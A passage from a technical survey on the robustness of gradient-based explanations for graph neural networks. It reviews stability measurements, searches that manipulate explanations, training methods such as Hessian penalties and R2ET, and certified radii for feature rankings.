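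Agarwal, Queen and colleagues tested eight explainers, including vanilla gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, on three-layer networks. PGExplainer was the most stable, with an instability about 35% below the average of the others. In the earlier experiments, PGExplainer did about as badly as random edges (0.364 versus 0.376 on credit defaulter, and 0.381 versus 0.378 on ogbn-arxiv). The two studies differ in their data, networks and distance measures, and in how strictly they require the prediction to stay the same. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so the ranking of explainers in one study is weak evidence of their ranking in another.

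The earlier warning about faithfulness also applies to their results for node features. On the artificial graphs, 4 of the 11 features carry information about a node's label and the rest are redundant. Vanilla gradients gave the most faithful feature explanations of all the methods tested, but these were only 0.001 better than random explanations.

### Repeating the explanation on the same input

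In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) gave vanilla gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation a stability of 1.00, the highest possible score, for both features and edges. The score compares repeated explanations of the same prediction by the same network, with nothing perturbed. Computing a gradient involves no random steps, so a score of 1.00 is expected. They state that their measure differs from robustness to changed inputs and is meant to identify explainers that need several runs.

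Nerini and colleagues use eight explainers, two of which, GNNExplainer and GraphMASK, involve randomness. They scale each explanation to length 1, measure the distance between two explanations, halve it and subtract the result from 1. Over four types of task, GNNExplainer scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for edges, and GraphMASK scored between 0.80 and 0.89.

GNNExplainer's score of 0.96 and the results of Agarwal and colleagues, who found its instability to be within 0.002 of that of random edges on five datasets, can both be true. Suppose an explainer gives every edge nearly the same weight, with independent random variation of about 6% in each run. Two such explanations point in almost the same direction and score 0.96. But the random variation alone determines which edges have the highest weights, so a mask of the top 25% is different every time. It is unclear whether GNNExplainer's masks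 looked like this, but the example shows that a score of 0.96 does not guarantee a reproducible list of top edges.

A comparison of GNNExplainer with a gradient under noise should therefore first measure how much GNNExplainer's explanations vary between runs on the same input. If two runs on the original input differ as much as a run on the original and a run on the noisy copy, the noise has had no measurable effect. GNNExplainer's instability score in the earlier experiments could come entirely from this variation between runs.

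Perfect repeatability is not evidence of faithfulness either. Nerini and colleagues measured how often changing features in the order ranked by the explanation lowered the network's output faster than changing them in random order. On node classification, this happened 61% of the time for vanilla gradients and 94% for gradient times input, though both had a stability of 1.00. The 61% somewhat understates the faithfulness of vanilla gradients because the measure counts ties as failures.

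### Retraining the network

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, tested whether explanations agree when a network is retrained, using 13 datasets and four types of graph network. For each combination, they trained five networks with different starting weights and different splits of the data. They averaged integrated gradients over ten example nodes from each class and kept the top 20 features.

The measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one. It ranged from 0.038 to 1.000, and most values were below 0.4. For a graph attention network on CiteSeer, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, it was 0.111, so two networks trained for the same task shared about 4 of their 20 top features.

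The overlap expected by chance is different for CiteSeer than for ogbn-arxiv. Two random lists of 20 from CiteSeer's 3,703 features would share about 0.1 features on average, so sharing four is far more than chance would produce. The explanations clearly reflect something the networks have in common, even though most of each list is specific to one network.

The highest agreement values are more suspect than the low ones. For the graph isomorphism network, agreement was perfect on Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages with five classes. Given only the 20 selected features, the network had an accuracy of 0.200 in every run, which is also what it would get by putting every node in the same class if accuracy is averaged over the classes. On Photo, a graph of Amazon products with eight classes, the same type of network had an agreement of 0.951 and an accuracy of 0.134 with the selected features,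 close to the 0.125 expected from a constant guess. The agreement may be high because many features tied at zero and the software picked the same ones each time by their position in the list.

Graph convolutional networks reached an agreement of 0.902 on Cora but stayed below 0.55 on the other datasets. With ten features per class, the five Cora networks had an accuracy of 0.680 with a standard deviation of 0.000. Five networks with different starting weights and training data would not normally match that closely. The runs may have been less independent than the description suggests, in which case the agreement of 0.902 is too high.

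Sahoo and Mishra also measured how much the feature list depends on the choice of example nodes. Their method always picks the same ten nodes from a given network, so the list is repeatable. When they instead drew the nodes at random, keeping the trained network fixed and using gradient times input, the Jaccard index between lists was 0.192 on Cora, 0.116 on CiteSeer and 0.431 on Wisconsin, a small graph of university web pages. On CiteSeer, two lists from the same network therefore shared only about 4 of 20 features, roughly as many as two lists from separately trained attention networks.

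## Searches for the feature change that alters an explanation most

Random noise rarely points in the direction that changes an explanation most. In the three-node example, a change to the target's features must reach a length of 0.49 before the order of its two features can reverse. At a length of 0.5, only about 6% of random directions reverse the order, so ten random tries will more likely than not produce no reversal. A change of the same length in the best direction, (2, 1), does reverse it.

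A search uses optimisation to look for the feature change that alters the explanation most. The change it finds gives a lower limit on the worst-case instability, whereas a theorem gives an upper limit. If a search found a reversal at length 0.6, the smallest reversing change would be at most 0.6 long, and the curvature bound already shows that it is longer than 0.16. A search that finds no reversal does not prove that there is none.

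The gap between the effects of random and worst-case changes grows with the number of features. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) show why in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, using a score of the form g(w·x), where w is a list of weights and g is a curved function. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient in proportion to w·δ. If every feature can move by ε in either direction, w·δ is largest when each feature's change matches the sign of its weight, and it then equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel. For d weights of equal size, the worst-case change alters the gradient about √d times as much as a typical random one. This factor is about 5 for the 27 features of German credit and 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

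However, all the entries of this model's gradient grow or shrink by the same factor, so neither their ranking nor the normalised scores that Ghorbani and colleagues use in their experiments can change. A ranking can change only if the network has at least two hidden units with different weights, as the three-node example does.

### The optimisation problem

Let I(x) be the explanation of input x, and let D measure the difference between two explanations. The search tries to

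maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and an unchanged prediction.

Ghorbani and colleagues limit how much any single feature can change, while Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) limit the Euclidean length of δ in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*.

The choice of D affects what the search finds. In an image example from Chen and colleagues, a perturbed explanation that shared 92% of the original's top 50 pixels was farther from the original than one that shared only 36%. They also report that searches targeting the ranking disrupt explanations more than searches that maximise a distance. Top-k overlap is hard to optimise because it changes only in jumps, so Ghorbani and colleagues instead minimise the total importance of the features originally in the top k. This total varies smoothly if the network does.

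As with the stability theorem, the result depends on whether "an unchanged prediction" means the same label or the same probabilities. In the three-node example, the feature change of length 0.5 that reverses the explanation keeps the label but raises the probability of class A from 0.80 to 0.92. If the probability has to stay at 0.80, only the target's second feature can change, and it has to change by 1.1, more than twice as much. With thousands of features, the same condition usually restricts the search only slightly, because it rules out only one direction of change.

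### Why the search replaces ReLU with softplus

Improving the feature change δ step by step requires the derivative of the explanation with respect to the input. Since the explanation is itself a gradient, this means computing second derivatives. The second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at an input of 0, where it does not exist.

The lender's formula shows the problem. At (0.901, 0.900) the gradient is (1, 0), and it stays (1, 0) for every small step that does not cross the corner. The corner is only 0.0007 away, but the derivatives don't indicate which direction it is in.

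Softplus has a usable second derivative, so both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, substitute it for ReLU during the search. A large sharpness β makes softplus follow ReLU closely but gives the search almost no signal away from the corners. For an applicant at (0.9, 0.8), the second derivative is about 2 when β is 10, but about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ when β is 1,000.

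Both groups then test the perturbed input on the original ReLU network, so a successful result is valid for that network even if the substitute was crude. A crude substitute can only make the search miss changes that exist.

### Results on image networks

Ghorbani and colleagues sampled 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and explained how a pre-trained network, SqueezeNet, classified them. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those of a reference input. Each search took 300 steps and kept the image that most disrupted the explanation but still had the original label. One version lowered the importance of the top pixels, another moved the centre of the importance map, and a third drew importance towards a chosen region, in one example from a truck to a cloud above it.

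As a baseline, they moved every pixel up or down at random by the full allowance. At an allowance of 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, this kept less than 30% of the original top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. The first two searches reduced the overlap considerably more, and they affected integrated gradients least.

Random changes had already removed more than 70 percentage points of the overlap, so the searches could remove less than 30 more. Ghorbani and colleagues note, however, that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. In an image, one pixel can replace its neighbour in the top 1,000 without changing which object the map highlights. Node features such as debt and credit use are not interchangeable in this way, so replacing one with another changes the meaning of the explanation.

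Dombrowski and colleagues set a harder task. They chose the explanation they wanted in advance and searched for an image that would produce it, by minimising

‖I(x + δ) − target‖² + γ ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖².

Here g is the vector of network outputs and γ sets the weight given to keeping them constant. The target was the explanation of a different image, so a picture of a dog could receive the explanation of a picture of a cat. The formula has no term for the size of δ, but the altered images remained very similar to the originals.

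They tested this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, using 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods, including plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The manipulated explanations closely resembled their targets, every label stayed the same, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. Results were comparable with three other architectures and on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images. Because the outputs barely changed, a shift in the class probabilities cannot account for the changes in the explanations.

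### The surface of constant output

Dombrowski and colleagues explain their result geometrically. Inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a short move along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must bend sharply there. The principal curvatures measure this bending in different directions. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and moving a distance s along it turns the gradient by s/r radians.

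For the lender, the contour at 0.901 is two straight edges meeting at a right angle, where the gradient switches from debt to credit use. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds the corner. The rounded contour's smallest radius of curvature is 1.41/β, which is 1.41 when β is 1 and 0.0014 when β is 1,000. This is why their bound on how much the gradient turns is proportional to β.

Computing the explanation with a lower β brought the manipulated maps back towards the originals. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed explanation directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found this substantially harder. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, gave similar protection but took more computation, typically 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one. They also prove that, for a network with a single ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over noise from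 a particular distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient.

### Searches on graphs change edges

Searches of arXiv found no study that optimises node feature changes to alter an explanation while preserving the prediction, though such work may exist elsewhere. Even for attacks on predictions, Abbahaddou and colleagues note that most proposed defences concern graph structure and that progress against feature attacks has been limited.

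An early attack on graph explanations, *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (2021), also changes the prediction, so it does not measure instability in the sense used here. Two studies from 2024 try to preserve the prediction, but both change edges.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, attack GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, which all learn a mask over edges. The attacker knows the explainer's loss function and the edges it selected, but not its internal parameters. Their stronger attack approximates how the explainer adjusts its mask and picks the edge changes that most reduce the weight on the original explanation. Finding the best set of edges to change is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

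On MUTAG's molecules, two edge changes replaced about 65% of GNNExplainer's selected edges, compared with 35% for random changes. For GSAT, the figures were 70% and 26%. On a network of Amazon products, ten changes replaced 42% of GNNExplainer's edges, compared with 21% for random changes.

The most relevant result for gradients comes from a transfer test in which Li, Pang and colleagues gave the same altered graphs to SA, a gradient method that Baldassarre and Azizpour had applied to graphs. Across six datasets, 34% to 55% of the edges SA selected changed, compared with 13% to 19% when the graphs were altered at random. Computing a gradient involves no randomness, so variation between runs cannot explain the difference. The attack was not designed for SA, so a search aimed directly at SA could well change more edges.

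Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, assume an attacker with full knowledge of the network and of PGExplainer. Their method, GXAttack, gives each possible edge change a probability, adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent and then samples changes from them. It holds the node features fixed. On seven artificial graphs with known correct explanations, about three to seven edge changes lowered PGExplainer's accuracy, measured as overlap with the correct explanation, by 0.088 to 0.267. Fifteen random changes lowered it by at most 0.038.

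This is weaker evidence of instability than it appears. The attack changed almost no labels, but it moved the probability of the predicted class by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, compared with less than 0.05 for random changes. The random changes also reduced the cosine similarity between the explanations more than the attack did on six of the seven graphs, even though the attack was designed to reduce it.

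The transfer test raises a more serious problem. It includes an explainer that picks edges at random, which no attack can mislead, yet this explainer lost between 21% and 44% of its accuracy on six graphs, while PGExplainer lost between 30% and 46%. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the altered graph itself, for instance if the attack deletes edges that belong to the correct explanation. Li, Pang and colleagues rule out a similar shortcut by requiring the originally selected edges to stay in the graph. Grad-CAM's accuracy also fell under GXAttack, from 0.708 to 0.397 on one graph, but the random explainer lost the same proportion there, about 44%.

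### From edges to features

In a layer that sums neighbours' vectors, connecting the target to node v adds W_nbr x_v inside the activation, just as adding x_v to an existing neighbour's features would. In a network with one message-passing layer, a single new edge is therefore equivalent to changing a neighbour's features by a whole feature vector, which is not a small perturbation. With more layers, the edge also creates new paths between other nodes.

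The edge studies show that explanations of graph networks, including gradient explanations, can change substantially while the label stays the same. They do not show how much a ranking of node features changes when those features change by 0.01. When features are continuous, the image methods can be applied directly to test this, with the feature matrix in place of the pixels and softplus in place of ReLU during the search.

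The image results also don't indicate how large the effect would be. With 27 features per node, the worst change to the target node moves the gradient at most about five times as far as typical noise of the same length. If the search can also change ten neighbours, it has 297 features to adjust, and the limit rises to about 17 times.

Changing only a node's neighbours can alter its explanation. In the three-node example, raising node 2's second feature by slightly more than 1.1 reverses the ranking of the target's own features. An applicant could therefore receive a new explanation because of someone else's finances. The smallest change that reverses the ranking is 0.49 if only the target may change, and 0.45 if node 2 may change too. Changing a neighbour may also change that neighbour's own predicted label, so it is unclear which predictions the search should preserve.

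### What counts as a small change

Limits on how much a search may change an image rely on people being unable to see the difference, but node features have no such test. A change of 0.01 in a standardised income may be less than a rounding error, while the same change in a yes-or-no feature gives a value that no real person could have.

Li, Pang and colleagues restrict edge changes by requiring the number of edges per node to follow nearly the same distribution before and after the attack. This statistical test does not account for what the edges represent, so a chemically impossible bond added to a molecule could pass it. A similar test for features could check whether the altered values occur together in real data, but it would have the same weakness.

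On Cora, the smallest possible change is to add one word to a document or remove one. This change has length 1, which is too long for some of the curvature bounds to improve on the simple 2K bound. For the earlier three-layer network with weight norms of 2, the curvature bound is weaker than the 2K bound for any change longer than 0.57. Changes of length 1 are also not equally innocuous, because the word added or removed may fit many topics or only one.

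With a budget that counts words, a researcher could find the exact worst case for small budgets by trying every change, without any optimisation. A single document has only 1,433 possible one-word changes. It has about a million two-word changes, and trying them all is still feasible for a small network. Three-word changes number about 489 million, and allowing changes to neighbouring documents multiplies the count again, so the researcher would then need a search like those for edges.

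## Experiments on training networks for stabler explanations

Noise tests and searches start with a trained network, but researchers can also try to make explanations stabler during training by keeping the weights small, using smoother activations or penalising curvature directly. Training many networks that differ only in these settings shows how much weight norms matter in practice. The most complete experiment of this kind used images. Most graph studies of constrained weights measured predictions instead of explanations.

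### One image classifier trained 145 ways

Dombrowski and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 145 combinations of settings. They added random noise to all 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of up to 2.5% of the pixel range, and compared the gradient maps before and after. Their main measure was the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two maps differ only in scale and offset, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor cannot improve the result.

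The table shows ten of the networks at the highest noise level. λ is the strength of weight decay and ζ is the strength of a penalty on the Hessian.

| λ | Activation | ζ | Accuracy (%) | Correlation | Average weight norm | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.8 | 0.32 | 30.8 | – |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 0 | 88.6 | 0.45 | 11.4 | – |
| 0.005 | ReLU | 0 | 86.1 | 0.62 | 4.8 | – |
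| 0.01 | ReLU | 0 | 81.4 | 0.64 | 3.6 | – |
| 0 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 85.6 | 0.34 | 30.0 | 504 |
| 0 | Softplus, β = 1 | 0 | 85.6 | 0.61 | 27.8 | 59 |
| 0 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.00001 | 85.6 | 0.84 | 20.6 | 8.5 |
| 0 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.001 | 82.4 | 0.94 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.00001 | 85.6 | 0.72 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.000001 | 88.2 | 0.73 | about 11 | 17.7 |

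Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

w → w − α( ∂loss/∂w + λw ),

where α is the learning rate. With λ = 0.005, the correlation nearly doubled and accuracy rose slightly. Doubling λ again added only 0.02 to the correlation and cost almost five points of accuracy.

That last step helps much less than the theoretical bound suggests. In the matching softplus networks with β = 10, the average weight norm fell from 4.8 to 3.5. If every layer had the average norm, the Hessian bound would fall more than 30-fold, but the measured Hessian norm fell only from 9.5 to 5.4, and the correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

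Softplus improved stability while barely changing the weights. In networks trained without weight decay, lowering β from 10 to 1 raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.61 and did not reduce accuracy. In networks trained with weight decay of 0.0005, the same change lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 86.8%.

### Penalising the Hessian with random vectors

The third method adds the curvature at the training images to the loss:

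loss = classification loss + ζ Σ ‖Hess g‖²,

where g is the score of the winning class and the norm is the Frobenius norm. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this with a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ‖(Hess g) v‖² over such vectors equals the squared Frobenius norm. If the Hessian has 3 and 4 on the diagonal, for example, the expression is 9v₁² + 16v₂², which averages 25, the square of 5.

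The first backward pass gives the gradient. Its dot product with v is a single number, and a second backward pass from that number gives (Hess g) v. In their network, one random vector per image was enough to estimate the norm to within about 6%.

The penalty was the most effective of the three methods. With β = 10 and no weight decay, it raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 while accuracy stayed at 85.6%. This network's average weight norm was 20.6, more than five times that of the ReLU network with the strongest weight decay, whose correlation was only 0.64. Raising the correlation to 0.94 lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

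Combining all three methods gave a correlation of 0.73 and an accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 0.32 and 85.8% for the original network. The same combination raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that combining the methods helps most. However, the same network without weight decay also had a correlation of 0.73, with an accuracy of 85.7%, so at this setting weight decay improved accuracy but not stability.

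The noise in the paper's images is random, though the paper calls the images adversarial, so these correlations provide little evidence about worst-case changes. The paper also appears to train only one network for each combination of settings, so small differences between networks could come from their starting weights.

The methods helped less when the noise turned a few pixels fully black or white, and the benefit fell most for softplus and the Hessian penalty. Adding or removing a word in a Cora document is more like this kind of noise than like a small change to every pixel.

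### Smaller norms, less stable explanations

Two networks in the table have the same activation, Hessian penalty (ζ = 0.00001) and accuracy, but only one uses weight decay. Its weight norms are less than a quarter as large as the other's and its Hessian norm is less than half as large, but its explanations are less stable, with a correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.84. The same comparison at β = 5 gives correlations of 0.71 and 0.83.

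This is probably because weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, which does not improve a measure that ignores scale. If small weights have already reduced all the scores, a penalty on the size of the Hessian does less to make the network more linear. The paper does not report gradient norms, so this is an inference, but it fits the earlier argument about rescaling.

Weight decay made explanations more stable in networks trained without a Hessian penalty. Its effect therefore depends on what else the training controls, and neither a weight norm nor a Hessian norm is enough to rank networks by how stable their explanations are.

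### Controlling curvature layer by layer

Srinivas and colleagues control three parts of the network to reduce its normalised curvature (the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm) without computing a Hessian during training.

The first is the activation. Ordinary softplus returns ln(2)/β at an input of 0, which is 0.69 when β is 1 but 69 when β is 0.01, and stacking layers makes this offset worse. Their centred softplus subtracts it:

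(1/β) ln( (1 + e^{βx})/2 ).

As β approaches 0, this function approaches the straight line x/2. Each layer learns its own β, and training penalises large values.

The second part is the convolutions and fully connected layers. Each weight matrix is divided by its spectral norm, so that the resulting matrix has a norm of exactly 1. The third is batch normalisation. Forcing its Lipschitz constant to 1 made networks diverge or fail to train, so each layer instead learns an upper limit γ on the constant. The penalty adds up the β values and the logarithms of the γ values, with a separate weight for each sum. It depends only on these parameters, not on the training images.

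The table shows results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. All gradients are of the loss. The attack searches for an image change of length 0.1 that causes a wrong prediction.

| Training method | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 100 |
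| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4 | 38.0 | 100 |
| Low-curvature layers | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3 | 39.7 | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 270 |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 350 |
| CURE, a curvature penalty | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 500 |

The low-curvature layers reduced normalised curvature about fourfold with almost no loss of accuracy. Softplus with weight decay did equally well and took no extra time. Adding a penalty on the gradient norm brought the total reduction to about elevenfold. In tests with random noise of norm 0.001 to 0.1, the gradient of the network with this penalty changed about a tenth as much as the standard network's, relative to each gradient's norm.

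Srinivas and colleagues tested each component separately, which provides the most direct evidence about layer weight norms. Normalising only the convolutions gave them a spectral norm of exactly 1, but normalised curvature was 359, compared with 271 for the standard network. The increase may be chance, since the standard network's result varied by about 75 between runs, but there was no sign of a reduction. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation compensated for the constraint, because it can enlarge the activations again. Normalised curvature was 66 when they limited only batch normalisation and 57 when they used only centred softplus.

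They also found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature was nearly the same on both. The difference in norms probably arises because they differentiated the loss, whose gradient scales with the prediction error, and this error is usually smaller on training images. A low Hessian norm on training data may therefore show only that the network fits those data well.

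### Widening the gaps between ranked features

R2ET, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, targets the ranking itself. For a feature i in the top k and a feature j outside it, let h_ij be the gap between their gradient entries. Training minimises

classification loss − λ₁ Σ h_ij + λ₂ ‖Hess‖,

where the sum covers all such pairs. The second term widens the gaps, and the third slows the rate at which a perturbation can close them. Setting λ₁ to zero leaves a Hessian penalty. A cheaper variant compares only pairs of features near the cut-off, and neither version needs to search for a worst-case perturbation during training.

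Training could also widen the gaps just by enlarging all the gradients, although the Hessian term discourages this. Dividing each gap by the relevant curvature would remove the dependence on scale. Chen and colleagues tried such a ratio, but training hardly converged.

Their theoretical justification also has a weakness. It gives a lower bound on the average gap between an input and its perturbed copies, using only the gap and the Hessian at the input. In the lender's ReLU formula at (0.901, 0.900), the gap between debt and credit use is 1 and the Hessian is zero. The stated bound therefore puts the average gap at 1 or more for perturbations of any size, although the gap is −1 just beyond the corner. The bound can fail in the same way for a softplus network with a large β, because the Hessian at one point does not capture a sharp bend nearby.

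The experiments are more convincing than this bound because they measure top-k overlap. Each attack searched for an input change that reduced the gaps. The table gives the percentage of top-k features that stayed in the top k after the attack, with k = 50 for the graphs and images and k = 8 for the tabular datasets Bank and COMPAS.

| Training method | ADHD (graphs) | BP (graphs) | CIFAR-10 | Bank | COMPAS |
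|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.5 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| Weight decay | 47.6 | 69.4 | 64.2 | 82.4 | 87.7 |
| Softplus | 42.5 | 68.7 | 67.2 | 95.4 | 99.5 |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 58.2 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| R2ET without the Hessian term | 60.7 | 70.9 | 67.3 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| R2ET | 71.6 | 71.5 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 92.0 |

On ADHD, R2ET preserved about 36 of the top 50 features, compared with 23 without any defence. On BP, the Hessian penalty did better, but its classification AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) was 4.6 points lower than that of the less computationally demanding R2ET variant. On Bank, the Hessian penalty lowered the overlap in top features, and R2ET worked better without the penalty.

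Weight decay raised the overlap by only about one percentage point on average across the study's seven datasets, much less than its effect in the CIFAR-10 experiment above. Among other differences, this study used a search instead of random noise and measured top-k overlap instead of correlation. The strength of the weight decay may also have differed.

The graph results are relevant but do not settle the question for node features. They come from Siamese networks, which process two graphs with the same weights and compare the results, so each explanation concerns a comparison between graphs. The main text does not specify whether the input perturbation altered node features or edges. The attack also minimises the same gaps that R2ET widens, so an attack with a different aim might succeed more often.

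### Graph networks with constrained weights

Abbahaddou and colleagues constrain the weights of a graph convolutional network directly. Their method, GCORN, replaces each weight matrix with a nearby orthonormal one, whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The simplest version repeats the step

W → W ( I + ½( I − WᵀW ) ).

This step brings the factor by which W stretches each of its main directions closer to 1. Repeating it raises a factor of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Weight decay would instead shrink that factor further. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the layer's width but does not depend on the size of the graph.

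In these tests, they trained each network ten times and measured its accuracy, not its explanations, after perturbing node features. Under the stronger of two levels of random noise, accuracy on Cora was 57.6% with orthonormal weights and 41.7% with ordinary ones. Under a gradient-based search, the figures were 71.1% and 54.1%. On ogbn-arxiv, orthonormal weights improved accuracy by less than one percentage point in both tests.

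The same is true of two other methods from 2021. NIFTY (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*) normalises weights layer by layer and trains the network to give a node and its perturbed copies similar vectors. The paper measures instability as the share of nodes whose predicted label changes under noise. In *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux rescale attention scores to make attention layers Lipschitz. They aim to train deeper networks without exploding gradients with respect to the weights, not the features.

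Stable predictions do not guarantee stable explanations, even with orthonormal weights. For positive features, the lender's formula can be written with an orthonormal first layer. Its three hidden units are

- ReLU( 0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂ ),
- ReLU( 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ),
- ReLU( 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁ ),

and the readout weights are 0.707, 1 and 1. The readout has norm 1.58, and dividing it by 1.58 gives it norm 1. The lender can lower the cut-off by the same factor to keep every decision the same. Every layer then has a spectral norm of exactly 1, but the explanation still switches from debt to credit use at the corner.

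In networks trained on CIFAR-100, lower normalised curvature also did not reliably come with more robust predictions. Softplus with weight decay cut normalised curvature by about three quarters, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. CURE raised accuracy under attack by 24 percentage points, but its normalised curvature was considerably higher than that of the networks with low-curvature layers.

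Of the methods tested on images, softplus is the easiest to apply to graphs, while the Hessian penalty needs some care for node classification. In a batch of images, one backward pass from the sum of the scores returns each image's own gradient, because no image affects another's score. In a graph, one node's features can affect the scores of several nearby nodes, so the same pass returns the sum of those scores' gradients. Changes in the individual gradients could cancel in the sum and go unpenalized. Training could use a separate pass for each target node, or choose targets more than 2L hops apart in an L-layer network, so that no node's features affect two targets. Classifying whole graphs, such as molecules, avoids the problem.

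### When smaller weights stabilise a ranking

In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation layers, shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor rescales the scores without changing any ranking, just as shrinking the readout does. If a message-passing layer has separate weight matrices for a node and its neighbours, both must shrink by the same factor for this to hold. Shrinking only one changes how much the neighbours contribute relative to the node itself.

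With smooth activations, the effect depends on where the small weights are. The lender's formula with softplus, x₂ + softplus(x₁ − x₂), has the gradient (σ, 1 − σ), where σ is the sigmoid of β(x₁ − x₂). Setting β to 1 nearly removes the jump in this gradient, but smoothing alone does not move the point where the ranking changes, because debt still ranks first whenever x₁ is larger than x₂.

Adding 0.2x₁ to the formula gives debt a permanent advantage. The ranking now changes only where σ = 0.4, which requires credit use to exceed debt by 0.405/β, or 0.0004 when β is 1,000 and 0.405 when β is 1. Neither the added gap nor the smoother activation would have produced the larger margin alone, which supports combining the two in R2ET's objective.

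Shrinking the weights before an activation affects this distance in the same way as lowering β, while shrinking the readout weights has no effect. In general, small weights before smooth activations make a network closer to linear, and a linear network ranks its features the same way for every input. The order of two features can still change easily in a nearly linear network if their weights are almost equal in the linear network it approximates.

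### Stabler because the model is different

Adding 0.2x₁ also changes the lender's policy, since applicants with high debts now score higher. This illustrates the common objection that training for stability may make the explanation stable only by turning the network into a different and less accurate model.

Smoothing can have the same effect. If the lender replaces ReLU with centred softplus at β = 1, the applicant at (0.9, 0.5) scores 0.72 instead of 0.9. The cut-off is 0.8, so the lender would approve someone whom the original rule refuses. If the lender decides with the smoother network, the explanation correctly describes that network, but the network no longer follows the intended rule. A larger network could follow the rule more closely, but only if its output again bends sharply near the corner.

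The image experiments suggest that this trade-off is often mild at first. Training could remove most of the curvature in those networks with little or no loss of accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy began to fall only when the methods were applied more strongly.

Two networks with equal accuracy can still make different predictions. The CIFAR-10 networks with correlations of 0.34 and 0.84 each misclassify about 14.4% of the test images, so they could disagree on up to 29% of the images if their errors don't overlap. They could also agree on every prediction while relying on different features. A lender considering a smoother network should therefore compare its decisions with the old network's for each applicant, especially near the cut-off, and test whether the new explanations are faithful to the new network.

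## Certificates that an explanation will not change

Training can make explanations more stable on average, but it doesn't guarantee this for a particular applicant. A certificate proves that the explanation of one input stays the same, or nearly the same, for every change up to a stated size, called the certified radius.

A usable certificate has to specify four things:

- the explanation, including which output it differentiates and whether it averages over noise;
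- the allowed changes, including whose features may change and how to measure the size of the change;
- the guaranteed quantity, such as a distance between gradients, the order of two features or a top-k overlap;
- whether the proof is certain or holds only with high probability.

The prediction needs a separate guarantee. With two classes, if the scores differ by m and that difference has Lipschitz constant K, no perturbation with norm less than m/K can change the label. A much smaller perturbation may change how the explanation ranks the features.

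### A radius for the ranking

The simplest certificate uses the earlier result that, with a curvature bound of C, the gap between the absolute values of two gradient entries shrinks by at most √2 C‖δ‖. If feature i leads feature j by a gap g, it stays ahead as long as

‖δ‖ < g / (√2 C).

The worked numbers in this section are original calculations unless a source is named. For the earlier three-layer networks, the bound C is 28 with weight norms of 2 and 0.75 with weight norms of 1. With a gap of 0.2, the radius is about 0.005 for the first network and about 0.19 for the second. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of smaller weights, because networks with larger weights usually have larger gaps too. A certificate for a whole top-k list uses the gap between the entries ranked k and k + 1 as g.

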